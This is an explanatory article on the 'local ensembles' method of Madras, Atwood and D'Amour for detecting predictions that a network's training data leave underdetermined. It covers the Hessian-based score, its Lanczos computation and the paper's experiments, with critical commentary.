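# "Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles": Madras, Atwood and D'Amour on flagging unreliable predictions

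## Predictions that the training data do not settle

Local ensembles are a machine-learning method for detecting predictions that a model's training data do not determine. *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*, by David Madras, James Atwood and Alex D'Amour, introduced the method at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2020. Madras, of the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, did some of the research as an intern at Google Brain, where Atwood and D'Amour worked. The method scores each new input to a trained model. A high score means that other models of the same kind, which fit the training data equally well, would give a different prediction for that input. Computing the score requires the model and its training data, but no retraining and no correct answer for the new input.

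A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called parameters. One of the image classifiers in the paper has 1.37 million of them, which is small by current standards. Training changes the parameters in small steps to lower the training loss, a number that adds up the model's errors over all the training examples. It starts from random parameter values and takes the examples in random order, both determined by a number called the random seed. Repeating the training with a new seed but the same data, architecture and loss function produces a model with different parameters and, usually, almost the same training loss.

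A trained ensemble, or deep ensemble, is a set of networks trained in this way, each from its own seed. The more their outputs differ on an input, the more the prediction depends on the seed, and a user who has only one of the networks can't see this from its output. The drawback is that twenty networks take twenty training runs. Madras and colleagues wanted similar information from a single network. They estimate how far its prediction moves under small parameter changes that leave the training loss almost unchanged.

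### Three meanings of extrapolation

Madras and colleagues distinguish three meanings of extrapolation. The most familiar is prediction on an input outside the support of the training data, the region from which training inputs come. The word can also refer to a prediction with high statistical uncertainty. Bayesians measure this uncertainty by how much predictions vary across the parameter values that remain plausible given the data, and frequentists by how much the prediction would vary if one collected new data. The third meaning, which the paper addresses, is a prediction that depends strongly on arbitrary choices outside the learning problem, such as the random seed.

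A toy model shows how much predictions can differ between parameter settings that fit the training data equally well. Let the prediction be ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with two input features and two parameters. Suppose that in every training example the two features are equal, with values between 0 and 1, and that the target is this common value plus noise. Then the data determine only the sum w₁ + w₂, which comes out near 1. The settings (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (3, −2) all have the same training loss.

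The input (5, 5) lies far outside the training range, but every best-fitting model gives the same output there, about 5, whatever its seed. If the training examples were few and noisy, this prediction is also statistically uncertain, because it multiplies any error in the estimated sum by five. The input (1, 0) has an ordinary value for each feature, but the combination never occurred in training. The prediction there equals w₁, which could be anything. Plain gradient descent on these data never changes the difference w₁ − w₂, so the final prediction at (1, 0) depends on the value of that difference at the random starting point.

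The prediction at (1, 0) is underdetermined as Madras and colleagues define the term, because many different predictions for that input are equally consistent with the training data, the model architecture and the loss function. Whether a prediction is underdetermined therefore depends partly on the architecture. Forcing w₁ and w₂ to be equal would fully determine the prediction at (1, 0), at about 0.5, but that prediction would be wrong if the true output depended only on x₁.

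With neural networks, the training data settle some predictions more than others. Madras and colleagues trained twenty small networks on a noisy sine curve, with training inputs between −1 and 0 and between 1 and 2. The networks' outputs varied most to the left of −1 and to the right of 2, and less in the gap between 0 and 1, which also had no training data. Madras and colleagues still advise against trusting predictions in the gap, and concede that extrapolation may be harder to detect there.

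Madras and colleagues choose dependence on arbitrary choices over the other two meanings partly because deep networks often have far more parameters than the data can determine. Trained ensembles, whose members differ only in their seeds, also have a good record at estimating uncertainty (they cite a 2019 comparison by Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues). They infer that underdetermination is a key threat to reliability in deep learning. That seems reasonable, though it leaves open how large a share of a model's errors the seed accounts for. Their last reason is that the usual shortcuts for estimating statistical uncertainty from one trained model fail when predictions are underdetermined.

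### Lack of knowledge and noise

Machine-learning researchers commonly divide uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic kinds, a distinction that Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) survey in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the process that produces the data, such as noisy labels or overlapping classes. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing how that process works. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the two together, includes a test for epistemic uncertainty: someone who knew the exact probability of every label given the input would have none about that input, even if several labels remained possible.

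In the toy model, the scatter of the target at the input (0.5, 0.5) is aleatoric uncertainty. The uncertainty at (1, 0) is epistemic, because knowing the true relationship would remove it. Underdetermination is therefore one kind of epistemic uncertainty. Another is the error in the estimated sum w₁ + w₂, which matters at (5, 5), even though the best-fitting models all have the same value for that sum.

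*Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) makes much the same distinction with a formula. Uncertainty about a prediction averages over every model in the class, while multiplicity, the paper's term for inconsistency among good models, averages only over the Rashomon set. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) defines that set as all models with near-optimal performance. A local ensemble is roughly the part of such a set that lies close to one trained model.

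Many authors define epistemic uncertainty as the kind that more data would remove. Kendall and Gal's much-cited phrase of 2017 is "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data". *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) disputes this definition, and the dispute has practical consequences in the toy model. A million more examples with x₁ = x₂ would sharpen the estimate of the sum but not improve the prediction at (1, 0), which a single example with unequal features would settle, up to noise. The 2026 paper classes such cases separately, as epistemic uncertainty that only a change in where the data come from can remove. Other predictions are underdetermined only because the training data are sparse, and more data from the same source will settle those.

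The border between underdetermination and noise isn't fixed either. According to *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), a model that tracks more hidden variables can find structure in what a simpler model has to treat as irreducible noise. But the richer model will often have more ways of fitting the same data, so some of what counted as noise may become underdetermination.

### Underspecification

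Underspecification is the corresponding condition of a whole learning problem. D'Amour was also the first author of *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020), which calls a machine-learning pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors with equally strong held-out performance, meaning performance on examples that engineers set aside from the same source as the training data. The journal version (D'Amour and colleagues, 2022) adds that a pipeline is the full procedure for training and validating a predictor.

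In the study's basic experiment, the researchers ran one pipeline many times, changing only the seed, checked that the resulting models scored about the same on the usual test, and then gave them a harder one. For image recognition, they trained fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On ordinary test photographs, the models' average accuracy was 0.759, with a standard deviation of 0.001. On pixelated versions, the average fell to 0.197 and the standard deviation rose to 0.024. D'Amour and Heller (2021) add, in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, that a model's accuracy on one kind of corruption may be a poor guide to its accuracy on another. They also report a similar pattern for a larger model pre-trained on 300 million images, when only the seed of the final training stage varied.

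Most of the accuracy lost to pixelation was common to all fifty models. They lost about 56 percentage points on average, while the seed typically moved the result by two or three. The seed therefore affects how badly a particular model does but does not explain the overall drop. However, a spread in accuracy can understate how much the models differ, because two models with identical accuracy may fail on different photographs.

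The medical examples are perhaps more worrying because the engineers would have had less warning. D'Amour and Heller report that in a pipeline for detecting diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, the seed caused more variation on images from a new type of camera than standard validation would have suggested. In a dermatology pipeline, performance on particular skin types varied with the seed even though overall performance was stable.

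Choosing the best seed after training does not reliably solve the problem. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) tested whether seeds that were "lucky" in certified robustness, a formal guarantee that small changes to an input cannot alter the model's answer, kept their advantage on a second test set. They largely did on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but on a dataset called Mars Frost the correlation between results on the two test sets fell as low as 31.1%. Seeds also complicate comparisons between methods. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) added seed-to-seed variance to a statistical model of medical-imaging comparisons and found in simulations that this variance increases the evidence needed to claim that one model beats another.

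These studies compare whole predictors, which is too coarse for someone using a single model. A clinic that knows its pipeline is underspecified still doesn't know which of today's scans would get a different prediction under another seed. Seed dependence can also be very uneven within one model. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, trained language models from different seeds and measured how much their probabilities for each next token (a word or a piece of one) differed. Frequent tokens and function words converged across seeds faster and more reliably than rare tokens and content words. After an earlier phase of divergence, larger models converged again late in training, but smaller ones never did.

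The local ensemble score is computed separately for each input. It requires only one trained model, where D'Amour and colleagues needed fifty, and no labelled stress test. The underspecification study treats two models as equally good if they perform equally well on held-out data, while the local ensemble score considers models whose parameters are close to those of the trained model and whose training loss is almost the same. A change to the parameters might leave the training loss untouched and still hurt performance on held-out examples, so the score could include a model that an engineer with a validation set would have rejected.

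Despite this difference, the two lines of work came to share the term "underspecification". On 7 December 2021 Madras, Atwood and D'Amour posted a new version of their 2019 arXiv preprint, titled *Detecting Underspecification with Local Ensembles*. They replaced "extrapolation" throughout the text, and the "extrapolation score" became the "underspecification score", although some figures still have the old label on their axes. In place of the passage on the three meanings of extrapolation, the introduction defines what it means for a trained model to be "underspecified at a test input" and treats this as equivalent to the prediction there being underdetermined. The experiments, tables and numbers are the same as in the first arXiv version. The ICLR paper has one more experiment, in an appendix, which compares local ensembles with MC-dropout, a way to make an ensemble out of one network by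 randomly switching off some of its weights.

The new title extends "underspecification" to a single input as well as a whole pipeline. It is less confusing to keep that word for the learning problem and call the individual prediction underdetermined. The score is the same quantity under both titles.

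## How the local ensemble score is derived and computed

The local ensemble score depends on how sharply the training loss curves around the trained parameters and on how the prediction for a new input changes with each parameter. The curvature depends only on the model and its training data, so it can be computed once and reused for every new input.

### Flat directions of the training loss

A model has p parameters, θ, which take the values θ* after training, and its training loss is L(θ). The second derivatives of L at θ* form a p × p matrix H, the Hessian. An eigenvector of H is a direction ξ in parameter space that multiplication by H only rescales, so that Hξ = λξ, where the number λ is its eigenvalue. Because H is symmetric, it has p mutually perpendicular eigenvectors of length one, and any change to the parameters is a sum of moves along them.

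Suppose training has ended where the slope of the loss is zero. A small parameter change Δ then alters the loss by about

L(θ* + Δ) − L(θ*) ≈ ½ Σⱼ λⱼ (ξⱼᵀΔ)²

where ξⱼᵀΔ is the distance moved along the eigenvector ξⱼ. (Madras and colleagues drop the ½ when they write out this sum, which does not affect their argument.) A move of length 0.1 along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 10 raises the loss by 0.05. The same move along an eigenvector with eigenvalue zero leaves the loss unchanged, to this order of approximation. Flat directions are those with eigenvalues near zero.

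After a neural network is trained, the vast majority of its loss Hessian's eigenvalues are usually close to zero and a few are large, as Dawid, Huembeli and colleagues (2021) describe in *Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics*. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) also found most eigenvalues near zero in a small GPT-style language model trained on Shakespeare's text, where the largest was about 217.

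Part of the reason is symmetry. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on a positive input and output zero for a negative one. Doubling the weights into such a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's output unchanged, so the loss stays the same. According to *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2026), symmetries force some eigenvalues to be zero whatever the training data, and in one class of ReLU networks their number grows with the square of the network's width.

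The output stays the same along a flat direction of this kind for every input, so the direction does not make any prediction underdetermined. A prediction is underdetermined only if it changes along a direction in which the loss is flat. The score therefore has to depend on the prediction as well as the loss.

### The score

For a new input x', the prediction gradient g(x') is the vector of derivatives of the output ŷ(x', θ) with respect to each of the p parameters, taken at θ*. Sort the eigenvalues by magnitude, largest first, and choose a cutoff m beyond which they are small enough to count as flat. Let Uₘ be the matrix whose columns are the remaining p − m eigenvectors. Madras and colleagues define the score as

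Eₘ(x') = ‖Uₘᵀ g(x')‖

The vector Uₘᵀ g(x') contains the components of the prediction gradient along the flat directions, and the double bars denote its length, the square root of the sum of squares. A score of zero means that small moves in flat directions do not change the prediction, to first order. When Madras and colleagues compare their score with other methods, they write it as the sum of (ξⱼᵀg)² over all j > m, which is the square of the score. The squared score ranks inputs in the same order but is proportional to a variance rather than a standard deviation.

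Sorting by magnitude matters because some eigenvalues are negative. Training often stops at a saddle point, where the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. If a direction has an eigenvalue of −8, even a small move along it lowers the loss noticeably. Sorting by magnitude places this direction among the steep ones that the cutoff removes, whereas sorting by signed value would put it last and count it as flat.

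Madras and colleagues also use a variant of the score that replaces the prediction gradient with the gradient of the loss at the new input. The loss depends on the correct label, which is unknown for a new input, so they compute a score for each possible label and take the smallest.

### A two-parameter example

With its parameters renamed, the earlier toy model is ŷ = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂. Suppose the loss on each example is ½(y − ŷ)² and the training inputs are (1, 1) and (2, 2). The Hessian H doesn't depend on the labels y. The first input adds 1 to every entry of H and the second adds 4, so H is a 2 × 2 matrix with 5 in every position.

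The eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 10, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue 0. Moving along (1, −1) does not change the sum θ₁ + θ₂, which is all that the data determine. The prediction gradient at an input is the input itself, because the derivative of ŷ is x₁ with respect to θ₁ and x₂ with respect to θ₂. With m = 1, the score is |x₁ − x₂|/√2.

| New input | Score with m = 0 | Score with m = 1 | Score with m = 2 |
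|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 4.24 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.71 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0 |

The correct cutoff here is m = 1. The input (3, 3) lies outside the training range, but it scores zero because the training data determine the prediction there. The inputs (1, 0) and (1, −1) have smaller values but positive scores.

The other columns show the effect of a bad cutoff. Setting m = 0 removes nothing, so the score is the length of the whole prediction gradient, and (3, 3) wrongly gets the highest value. Setting m = 2 removes the flat direction too, so every input appears safe. The same errors occur to varying degrees in a large network, where a cutoff that is too low leaves in steep directions and exaggerates how much the prediction can vary, and one that is too high removes some of the variation that the score should detect.

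### What Proposition 1 proves

Madras and colleagues justify the formula with a short proposition about random parameter changes. Draw a random vector v with mean zero and covariance εI, which means that it has the same variance ε in every direction and no correlation between directions. Keep only the part of v that lies in flat directions, Δ = UₘUₘᵀv. Adding Δ to θ* gives one member of the local ensemble. To first order, its prediction at x' differs from the original by P(x') = g(x')ᵀΔ. The proposition states that

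SD(P(x')) = √ε · Eₘ(x')

where SD is the standard deviation over random draws of v.

The proof takes three steps. The columns of Uₘ have length one and are at right angles, so UₘᵀUₘ is the identity matrix, and the covariance of Δ simplifies:

UₘUₘᵀ (εI) UₘUₘᵀ = ε UₘUₘᵀ

The variance of a weighted sum gᵀΔ is gᵀ Cov(Δ) g, which gives

Var(P(x')) = ε gᵀUₘUₘᵀg = ε ‖Uₘᵀg‖² = ε Eₘ(x')²

Taking square roots completes the proof. With ε = 0.01, for example, the predictions at (1, 0) in the toy model have a standard deviation of 0.071. Since ε is the same for all inputs, ranking inputs by score also ranks them by this standard deviation.

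The result applies to linearized predictions, which are exact in the toy model but reliable in a neural network only for small parameter changes. It also assumes that the random parameter changes have equal variance in every flat direction, a choice that depends on how the parameters are scaled.

Madras and colleagues list among their contributions a theoretical demonstration that the score approximates the variance of a *trained* ensemble. The proposition proves less than that, because its proof does not involve training. The link does hold in the toy model. Plain gradient descent never moves the parameters along (1, −1), so if the starting values vary across seeds with variance ε in every direction, the fully trained models differ in exactly the way the proposition assumes. No such argument covers deep networks, where different seeds may lead to distant solutions. Experiments are needed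 to test whether the score matches the disagreement among separately trained networks, and they require a way to compute the score for models with far more than two parameters.

### The algorithm

For the image classifier with 1.37 million parameters, the Hessian has about 1.9 trillion entries and would fill 7.5 terabytes at four bytes each. Nor could anyone list the flat directions, since nearly all of the 1.37 million eigenvectors are flat. Madras and colleagues avoid both problems by finding only the m steepest eigenvectors. If Vₘ is the matrix with these as its columns, then VₘVₘᵀg is the part of the prediction gradient in steep directions, and subtracting it leaves the flat part:

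Eₘ(x') = ‖g(x') − VₘVₘᵀ g(x')‖

Finding the steep eigenvectors requires only Hessian-vector products, the results of multiplying H by a given vector v. The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient of the training loss changes as the parameters move along v. A program can approximate it by computing the gradient at two nearby points, θ* + hv and θ* − hv, and dividing the difference by 2h. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, do this for language models with up to 100 billion parameters, using about two ordinary gradient computations per product. Madras and colleagues refer to a technique Barak Pearlmutter published in 1994, which computes the product by automatic differentiation, without the approximation.

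The Lanczos iteration uses these products to approximate eigenvectors of H. It starts from a random vector q₁ of length one. Each step multiplies the latest vector by H, subtracts the components along the latest two vectors, and rescales the remainder to length one, which gives the next vector. After k steps, the coefficients from the subtractions and rescalings form a k × k matrix with non-zero entries only on the diagonal and directly beside it. The eigenvalues of this small matrix approximate some of those of H, and its eigenvectors give the weights for combining q₁, …, qₖ into approximate eigenvectors of H. The approximations converge soonest for eigenvalues at either end of the range that are well separated from the rest.

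In exact arithmetic, every new vector would be at right angles to all the earlier ones. Rounding errors gradually destroy this orthogonality, and the iteration starts to find copies of the same eigenvalue, called ghosts. To prevent this, Madras and colleagues re-orthogonalize at each step by subtracting from the new vector its components along all the previous vectors, then repeating the subtraction. The procedure, including this step, fits in fewer than 20 lines of Python.

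Once the steep eigenvectors are stored, scoring a new input takes one prediction gradient and one projection. Madras and colleagues count this as an advantage over methods that use the inverse Hessian, which generally have to solve a new problem for each input.

Madras, Atwood and D'Amour write that the Lanczos iteration returns good estimates of the top m eigenvectors after m iterations, which is too optimistic. Granziol, Wan and Garipov (2019) list this belief among common misconceptions in *Deep Curvature Suite*. In one of their tests, 30 steps on a random 10,000 × 10,000 matrix gave 30 values spread over the whole range of eigenvalues, including the most negative, rather than the top 30. A random matrix is a hard case because its eigenvalues form a continuous band. Network Hessians tend to have some isolated large eigenvalues, which are easier to find, and finding large negative ones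 is useful when the ranking is by magnitude. Still, it is safer to run more than m iterations and keep only the vectors that have converged.

Noise is another source of error. Madras and colleagues estimated each Hessian-vector product for the image classifier from five random batches of 16 images, so the matrix effectively changed slightly at each step. Re-orthogonalization keeps the vectors at right angles but can't make them accurate. On one of the small sine-curve networks, some estimated eigenvectors pointed well away from the true ones, yet removing them still helped the score detect inputs outside the training range. Madras and colleagues suggest that this model's flat subspace is relatively small, so a badly estimated vector will mostly miss it. That explanation wouldn't apply to a large network, where almost every direction is flat. Removing a badly estimated vector there would mostly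 remove a flat direction, which does little harm, but would leave a steep one in place.

### Choosing the cutoff m

Madras and colleagues recommend the smallest m for which the loss is relatively flat in all the remaining directions. What counts as flat is "ultimately a judgment call for the user", but they offer one heuristic, based on fixing the length r of a small move and a tolerance τ for the resulting change in loss. By the formula for the loss, a move of length r in the remaining directions changes it by at most ½|λₘ₊₁|r², where λₘ₊₁ is the largest remaining eigenvalue, so m is the number of eigenvalues with magnitude above 2τ/r². With r = 0.1 and τ = 0.01, the threshold is 2, so the toy model's direction with eigenvalue 10 is clearly steep. The tolerance must account for dataset size, because the loss is a sum over examples and duplicating the data doubles every eigenvalue.

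m is easier to choose when there is a visible gap between the large and small eigenvalues. Kempkes, Spiegelberg and colleagues used such a gap to choose m in *Detecting underdetermination in parameterized quantum circuits* (2025). Their models are quantum computer programs with adjustable settings in place of a network's weights, and they set m = 5 for one circuit with 14 parameters. For classifiers, Dawid and colleagues cite evidence that the number of clearly steep directions is roughly the number of classes minus one.

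Dawid and colleagues instead used the scores to choose m for their own network, which identifies phases of matter and has on the order of a thousand parameters. A score can only fall as m rises, because each step removes another component. They took the smallest m at which the scores of all test points began to level off, which was 12. This rule is convenient, but it does not directly check that the loss is flat in the remaining directions.

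If no gap exists and the data determine all the parameters, there may be no suitable m. Madras and colleagues consider this unlikely for deep networks. On the sine curve, for one network, the score separated inputs inside and outside the training range with an AUC above 0.9 at m = 2, and did best at m = 10. AUC is the chance that the score ranks a random outside input above a random inside one. Choosing m by AUC requires examples of the inputs to be flagged, which are often unavailable.

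In an appendix to the ICLR paper, Madras and colleagues test whether the supposedly flat directions are flat for parameter changes of a realistic size. They took networks trained on four tabular datasets, changed the parameters randomly in those directions, and measured the training loss again. The loss rose less as m increased. For most values of m, it also rose much less than under MC-dropout, which switches off random weights, even though the parameter changes had the same average size. This supports the name "local ensemble", because for a reasonable m the perturbed models fit the training data about as well as the original.

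### Storage

The main practical limit is memory. For the image classifier, Madras and colleagues removed 3,000 directions, each a vector of 1.37 million numbers. Storing these vectors at four bytes per number takes about 16 gigabytes, while the model itself takes 5.5 megabytes. The researchers acknowledge that memory influenced their choice of m, the number of directions removed, and that a higher value would have improved some results.

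For large models, memory is an even bigger problem relative to running time. On a language model with 7 billion parameters, one Lanczos iteration took Granziol and Juarev about 24 seconds, using a thousandth of the data and no re-orthogonalization. At that rate, 3,000 iterations would take a tolerable 20 hours or so, but storing the 3,000 vectors would take 84 terabytes. Some related methods need less memory. For example, *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score* (Miani, Beretta and Hauberg, 2024) presents one whose memory use grows only logarithmically with the number of parameters.

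### Does the score match separately trained networks?

To test the score against a trained ensemble, Madras and colleagues used four standard tables of data: Boston (house prices), Diabetes (progression of the disease), Abalone (the age of shellfish) and WineQuality (ratings of wines). For each one they trained twenty networks that differed only in their seeds. For every test input they computed the standard deviation of the twenty predictions and the average of the twenty local ensemble scores, one from each network. The correlations between the two were:

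| Dataset | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Boston | 0.76 |
| Diabetes | 0.50 |
| Abalone | 0.76 |
| WineQuality | 0.87 |

So the score carries over, imperfectly, to networks trained from scratch. A correlation of 0.87 means that a straight-line fit accounts for about three quarters of the variance, and a correlation of 0.50 for only one quarter. The averaging probably makes the method look better than it would in practice, because someone with a single network gets a single score per input, which is likely to be noisier than the mean of twenty.

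Madras and colleagues attribute the weak result on Diabetes to noisier data, because the twenty predictions had standard deviations about ten times as large as on the other datasets. In their plots, the standard deviations reach about 16 for Diabetes and little more than 2 for Boston. This is not very convincing evidence of noise, because the paper mentions rescaling the input features but not the targets, and the Diabetes target runs from 25 to 346 while the Boston prices run from 5 to 50. If the networks predicted the targets in their original units, much of the difference in spread comes from the units. Units don't affect a correlation, so the weak result may have another cause.

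Kempkes and colleagues repeated the test on twenty quantum circuits that classified two species of iris, and found a correlation of 0.86 with m = 6. They expected an imperfect match because regions of high loss may lie between separately trained models, so that small changes to one never reach the others. Madras and colleagues accept that equally good models can lie far apart. Their argument relies only on there being some nearby models that fit as well but predict something different, which is enough to make a prediction underdetermined.

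## Whether the score finds inputs on which a model fails

Knowing that other models would disagree is useful to someone with a single model mainly if disagreement points to errors. To test the score, Madras and colleagues train models with deliberate blind spots, kinds of input that the training data give no information about. They then measure how well the score ranks blind-spot inputs above ordinary ones. This usually tests whether the score detects blind-spot inputs, not whether it detects wrong predictions. They report results for both only in an experiment on photographs of faces.

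### Inputs outside the training range

The score has an AUC of over 0.9 on the sine curve, but it could still perform poorly in the gap between the two training intervals. The test inputs run from −3 to 4, and the gap, from 0 to 1, is one fifth of the part of that range without training data. If the inputs are spread evenly, a score that was perfect beyond the outer edges of the training intervals and no better than guessing in the gap would still have an AUC of 0.9. The networks disagree less in the gap, probably because each has to fit training data on both sides of it.

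### Broken collinearity in tabular data

The next blind spot resembles the toy model with two equal features. Madras and colleagues took the four tables from the correlation test and added one to five new features, each a weighted average of two existing features chosen at random. During training, a network can rely on either the new feature or the two originals, because they carry the same information. Some test inputs keep this relationship. In the others, the new feature takes a value from its overall distribution regardless of the two originals, so each value is ordinary on its own and only the combination is new.

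The score has to rank the broken inputs above the intact ones. Madras and colleagues compared it with three nearest-neighbour methods, which flag an input if it is far from the closest example in a validation set. One measures distance between input features, one between all the network's internal activations, and one between the activations of its last hidden layer. The local ensemble score beat all three for every number of added features. In the ICLR version, they report that it also outperformed MC-dropout. They left out other methods that require special training because their own method works on any trained model.

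They also made the task harder by adding noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.5 to the new features, which themselves have a standard deviation of 1. They call the results fairly robust to this noise. Without noise, the plotted AUCs reach as high as 1.0, but at the highest noise level every method stays below 0.9 on three of the four datasets. Some decline is unavoidable because noise blurs the difference between intact and broken inputs.

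This experiment is the paper's best evidence that the score detects underdetermined predictions. It also suits the method unusually well, because it was built so that several ways of using the features are equally good. Madras and colleagues don't report whether the networks' predictions were worse on the broken inputs.

### Faces with a misleading attribute

CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs, each annotated with 40 yes-or-no attributes. Madras and colleagues chose one attribute as the label for a network to predict (Male or Attractive) and a second attribute (Eyeglasses or Wearing Hat), and trained only on photographs in which the two had the same value. In the Male/Eyeglasses task, every man in the training data wore glasses and no woman did. They then tested the network on 500 photographs in which the label and the second attribute matched and 500 in which they differed.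 The score should flag the photographs in which they differed.

| | Male / Eyeglasses | Male / Hat | Attractive / Eyeglasses | Attractive / Hat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error when they agree | 3% | 6% | 1% | 2% |
| Error when they disagree | 98% | 96% | 90% | 93% |
| AUC, local ensemble score (loss) | 0.770 | 0.684 | 0.454 | 0.456 |
| AUC, local ensemble score (prediction) | 0.364 | 0.544 | 0.519 | 0.582 |
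| AUC, MaxProb | 0.738 | 0.677 | 0.461 | 0.433 |
| AUC, nearest neighbour (pixels) | 0.561 | 0.550 | 0.521 | 0.547 |
| AUC, nearest neighbour (all activations) | 0.584 | 0.578 | 0.503 | 0.533 |
| AUC, nearest neighbour (last layer) | 0.589 | 0.517 | 0.480 | 0.497 |

MaxProb is one minus the probability that the network gives to its chosen class, so it is high when the network is unsure.

A network that relied only on glasses would be right on every photograph where the attributes agree and wrong on every photograph where they differ. The error rates are close to this pattern, so the photographs to flag are almost exactly the ones the network gets wrong. A good warning score should therefore have an AUC near 1, but the highest in the table is 0.770.

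Neither version of the score works on all four tasks. The version based on the loss gradient does best on both Male tasks, but its AUC is below 0.5 on both Attractive tasks. The version based on the prediction gradient does best on Attractive/Hat, but with an AUC of only 0.582. On Male/Eyeglasses its AUC is 0.364, so the photographs the network got wrong tended to have lower scores than the ones it got right. This version, which is the one Proposition 1 describes, has an average AUC of 0.50 over the four tasks, no better than guessing. The loss version averages 0.59 and MaxProb 0.58.

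Madras and colleagues write that their method performs best in most settings and is competitive in the rest. That holds only if one picks the better version of the method for each task, which requires labelled examples of the failures that a user will often not have.

Madras and colleagues looked to the Hessians of the four networks to explain why the score behaved differently across them. The loss version did badly on the two Attractive networks, which have larger eigenvalues. On Male/Eyeglasses and Attractive/Hat, where one version significantly beat the baselines, the score improved as m rose towards 3,000, and the largest negative eigenvalue was relatively small. The other two networks may not have trained close enough to a minimum. These explanations may be right, but four networks are too few to tell, and Madras and colleagues say the reason is unclear.

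### Why the loss version resembles MaxProb

The loss version computes a score for each possible label and keeps the smallest. A short calculation gives the effect of this choice for a network with two classes.

Let z be the network's raw output and q the probability of class 1 that it computes from z. The networks minimize the cross-entropy loss, whose derivative with respect to z is q − y, where y is the label, 0 or 1. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters is (q − y) times the gradient of z, written ∇z. Taking the smaller of the two possible scores gives

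loss score = min(q, 1 − q) · ‖Uₘᵀ ∇z‖

The first factor is exactly MaxProb, and the second is the length of the part of ∇z that lies in flat directions. Madras and colleagues make a looser version of this argument, noting that the smallest derivative of the loss, plotted against the predicted probability, has a shape similar to MaxProb's. The AUCs of the two methods in the table differ by at most 0.032.

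The first factor in the formula shrinks as the network becomes more confident, even when the network is wrong. It falls from 0.4 at 60% confidence to 0.01 at 99%. A photograph that the network misclassifies with 99% confidence will therefore score lower than one at 60%, unless its second factor is more than forty times as large.

The sine-curve test also used the loss version, with ten candidate targets between −1 and 1. If the loss is squared error, the first factor is proportional to the distance between the prediction and the nearest candidate. This factor grows as predictions move outside that range, so part of the good result on that test may come from extreme outputs rather than flat directions.

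### When every network learns the same shortcut

The face experiment suggests a more general objection, that the networks in a trained ensemble can agree on a wrong answer. This is an inference from the error rates, because Madras and colleagues trained one network per task and did not report how much networks trained from different seeds disagree. Suppose that other seeds also produced networks with 98% error on the photographs where sex and glasses disagree. Since there are only two possible answers, any two networks in the ensemble would give the same wrong answer on at least 96% of these photographs.

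A network that recognized men whatever they wore would fit the training photographs just as well, so by the paper's definition the predictions are underdetermined. But this network would probably need different internal features, which may put it too far away in parameter space for small changes to reach. In the toy model, the rival rules (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on a straight line along which the loss is constant and the prediction changes steadily. The derivative at any point on that line therefore reveals the disagreement, but this is not guaranteed in a deep network.

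Other work supports the first half of the objection, that standard training tends to produce models that rely on the shortcut. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) trained image classifiers on data with misleading cues that usually but not always matched the label, including a watermark on CelebA faces labelled as smiling or not. When the cue was simple, the models relied on it almost exclusively. In some cases, accuracy was nearly perfect on the groups where the cue matched the label and close to zero on a group where it did not, even though the training data contained a few counterexamples, which the models had often memorized.

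But networks that have learned a shortcut do not always agree. *Trust Me, I Know the Way* (2025) used a coloured version of MNIST in which colour predicted the digit perfectly. The members of a small ensemble became fully confident, but their predictions conflicted on virtually all test images. Disagreement was lower, though still high, in an ensemble of five, and it appeared only when the shortcut was strong. So the objection doesn't apply to every shortcut, and finding out whether it applies to a given one requires training several networks.

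Researchers have also found rival rules by deliberately searching for them. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) gives a method for learning a set of models that all fit the data but behave differently on out-of-distribution inputs. *Leveraging Diffusion Disentangled Representations to Mitigate Shortcuts in Underspecified Visual Tasks* (2023) uses an image generator to produce new combinations of features and trains an ensemble to disagree on them. Several models in the ensemble avoided the shortcut. The training data therefore permit rules that don't use the shortcut, but the researchers had to train the models to disagree in order to find them.

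Madras and colleagues conclude more cautiously than their abstract might suggest. They write that local ensembles do not fully replace trained ensembles, which can cover several separate solutions, and that the score isolates "one component of prediction unreliability". This is a fair answer for errors from noisy data, for instance, but less convincing for the faces, because those predictions are underdetermined and the experiment was meant to show that the score detects underdetermination. The objection would not apply to a narrower claim, that the score measures the disagreement among nearby models.

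### Misleading context in ordinary photographs

Madras's next work on this kind of failure, *Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems* (Madras and Zemel, 2021), used human annotations rather than the model's curvature to find photographs with misleading surroundings. Madras and Zemel worked with COCO-Stuff, a collection of everyday scenes with labels for both objects and backgrounds, and trained classifiers to decide whether a given thing is in the picture.

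Their first criterion uses context cues, which are things that usually appear with an object and take up more of the picture, as a road does with a car. A hard positive shows the object without its cues, such as cows on pavement, and a hard negative shows a cue without the object, such as a street with no cars. The second criterion compares people's captions for a photograph with typical captions for the object to find scenes whose overall subject, or "gist", is unusual.

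Madras and Zemel selected twelve objects whose hard examples were especially difficult and compared ways of training the same network. They made the same comparison on Waterbirds, an artificial dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. AUC here is the chance that the classifier ranks a hard example with the object above a hard example without it (for Waterbirds, one type of bird above the other).

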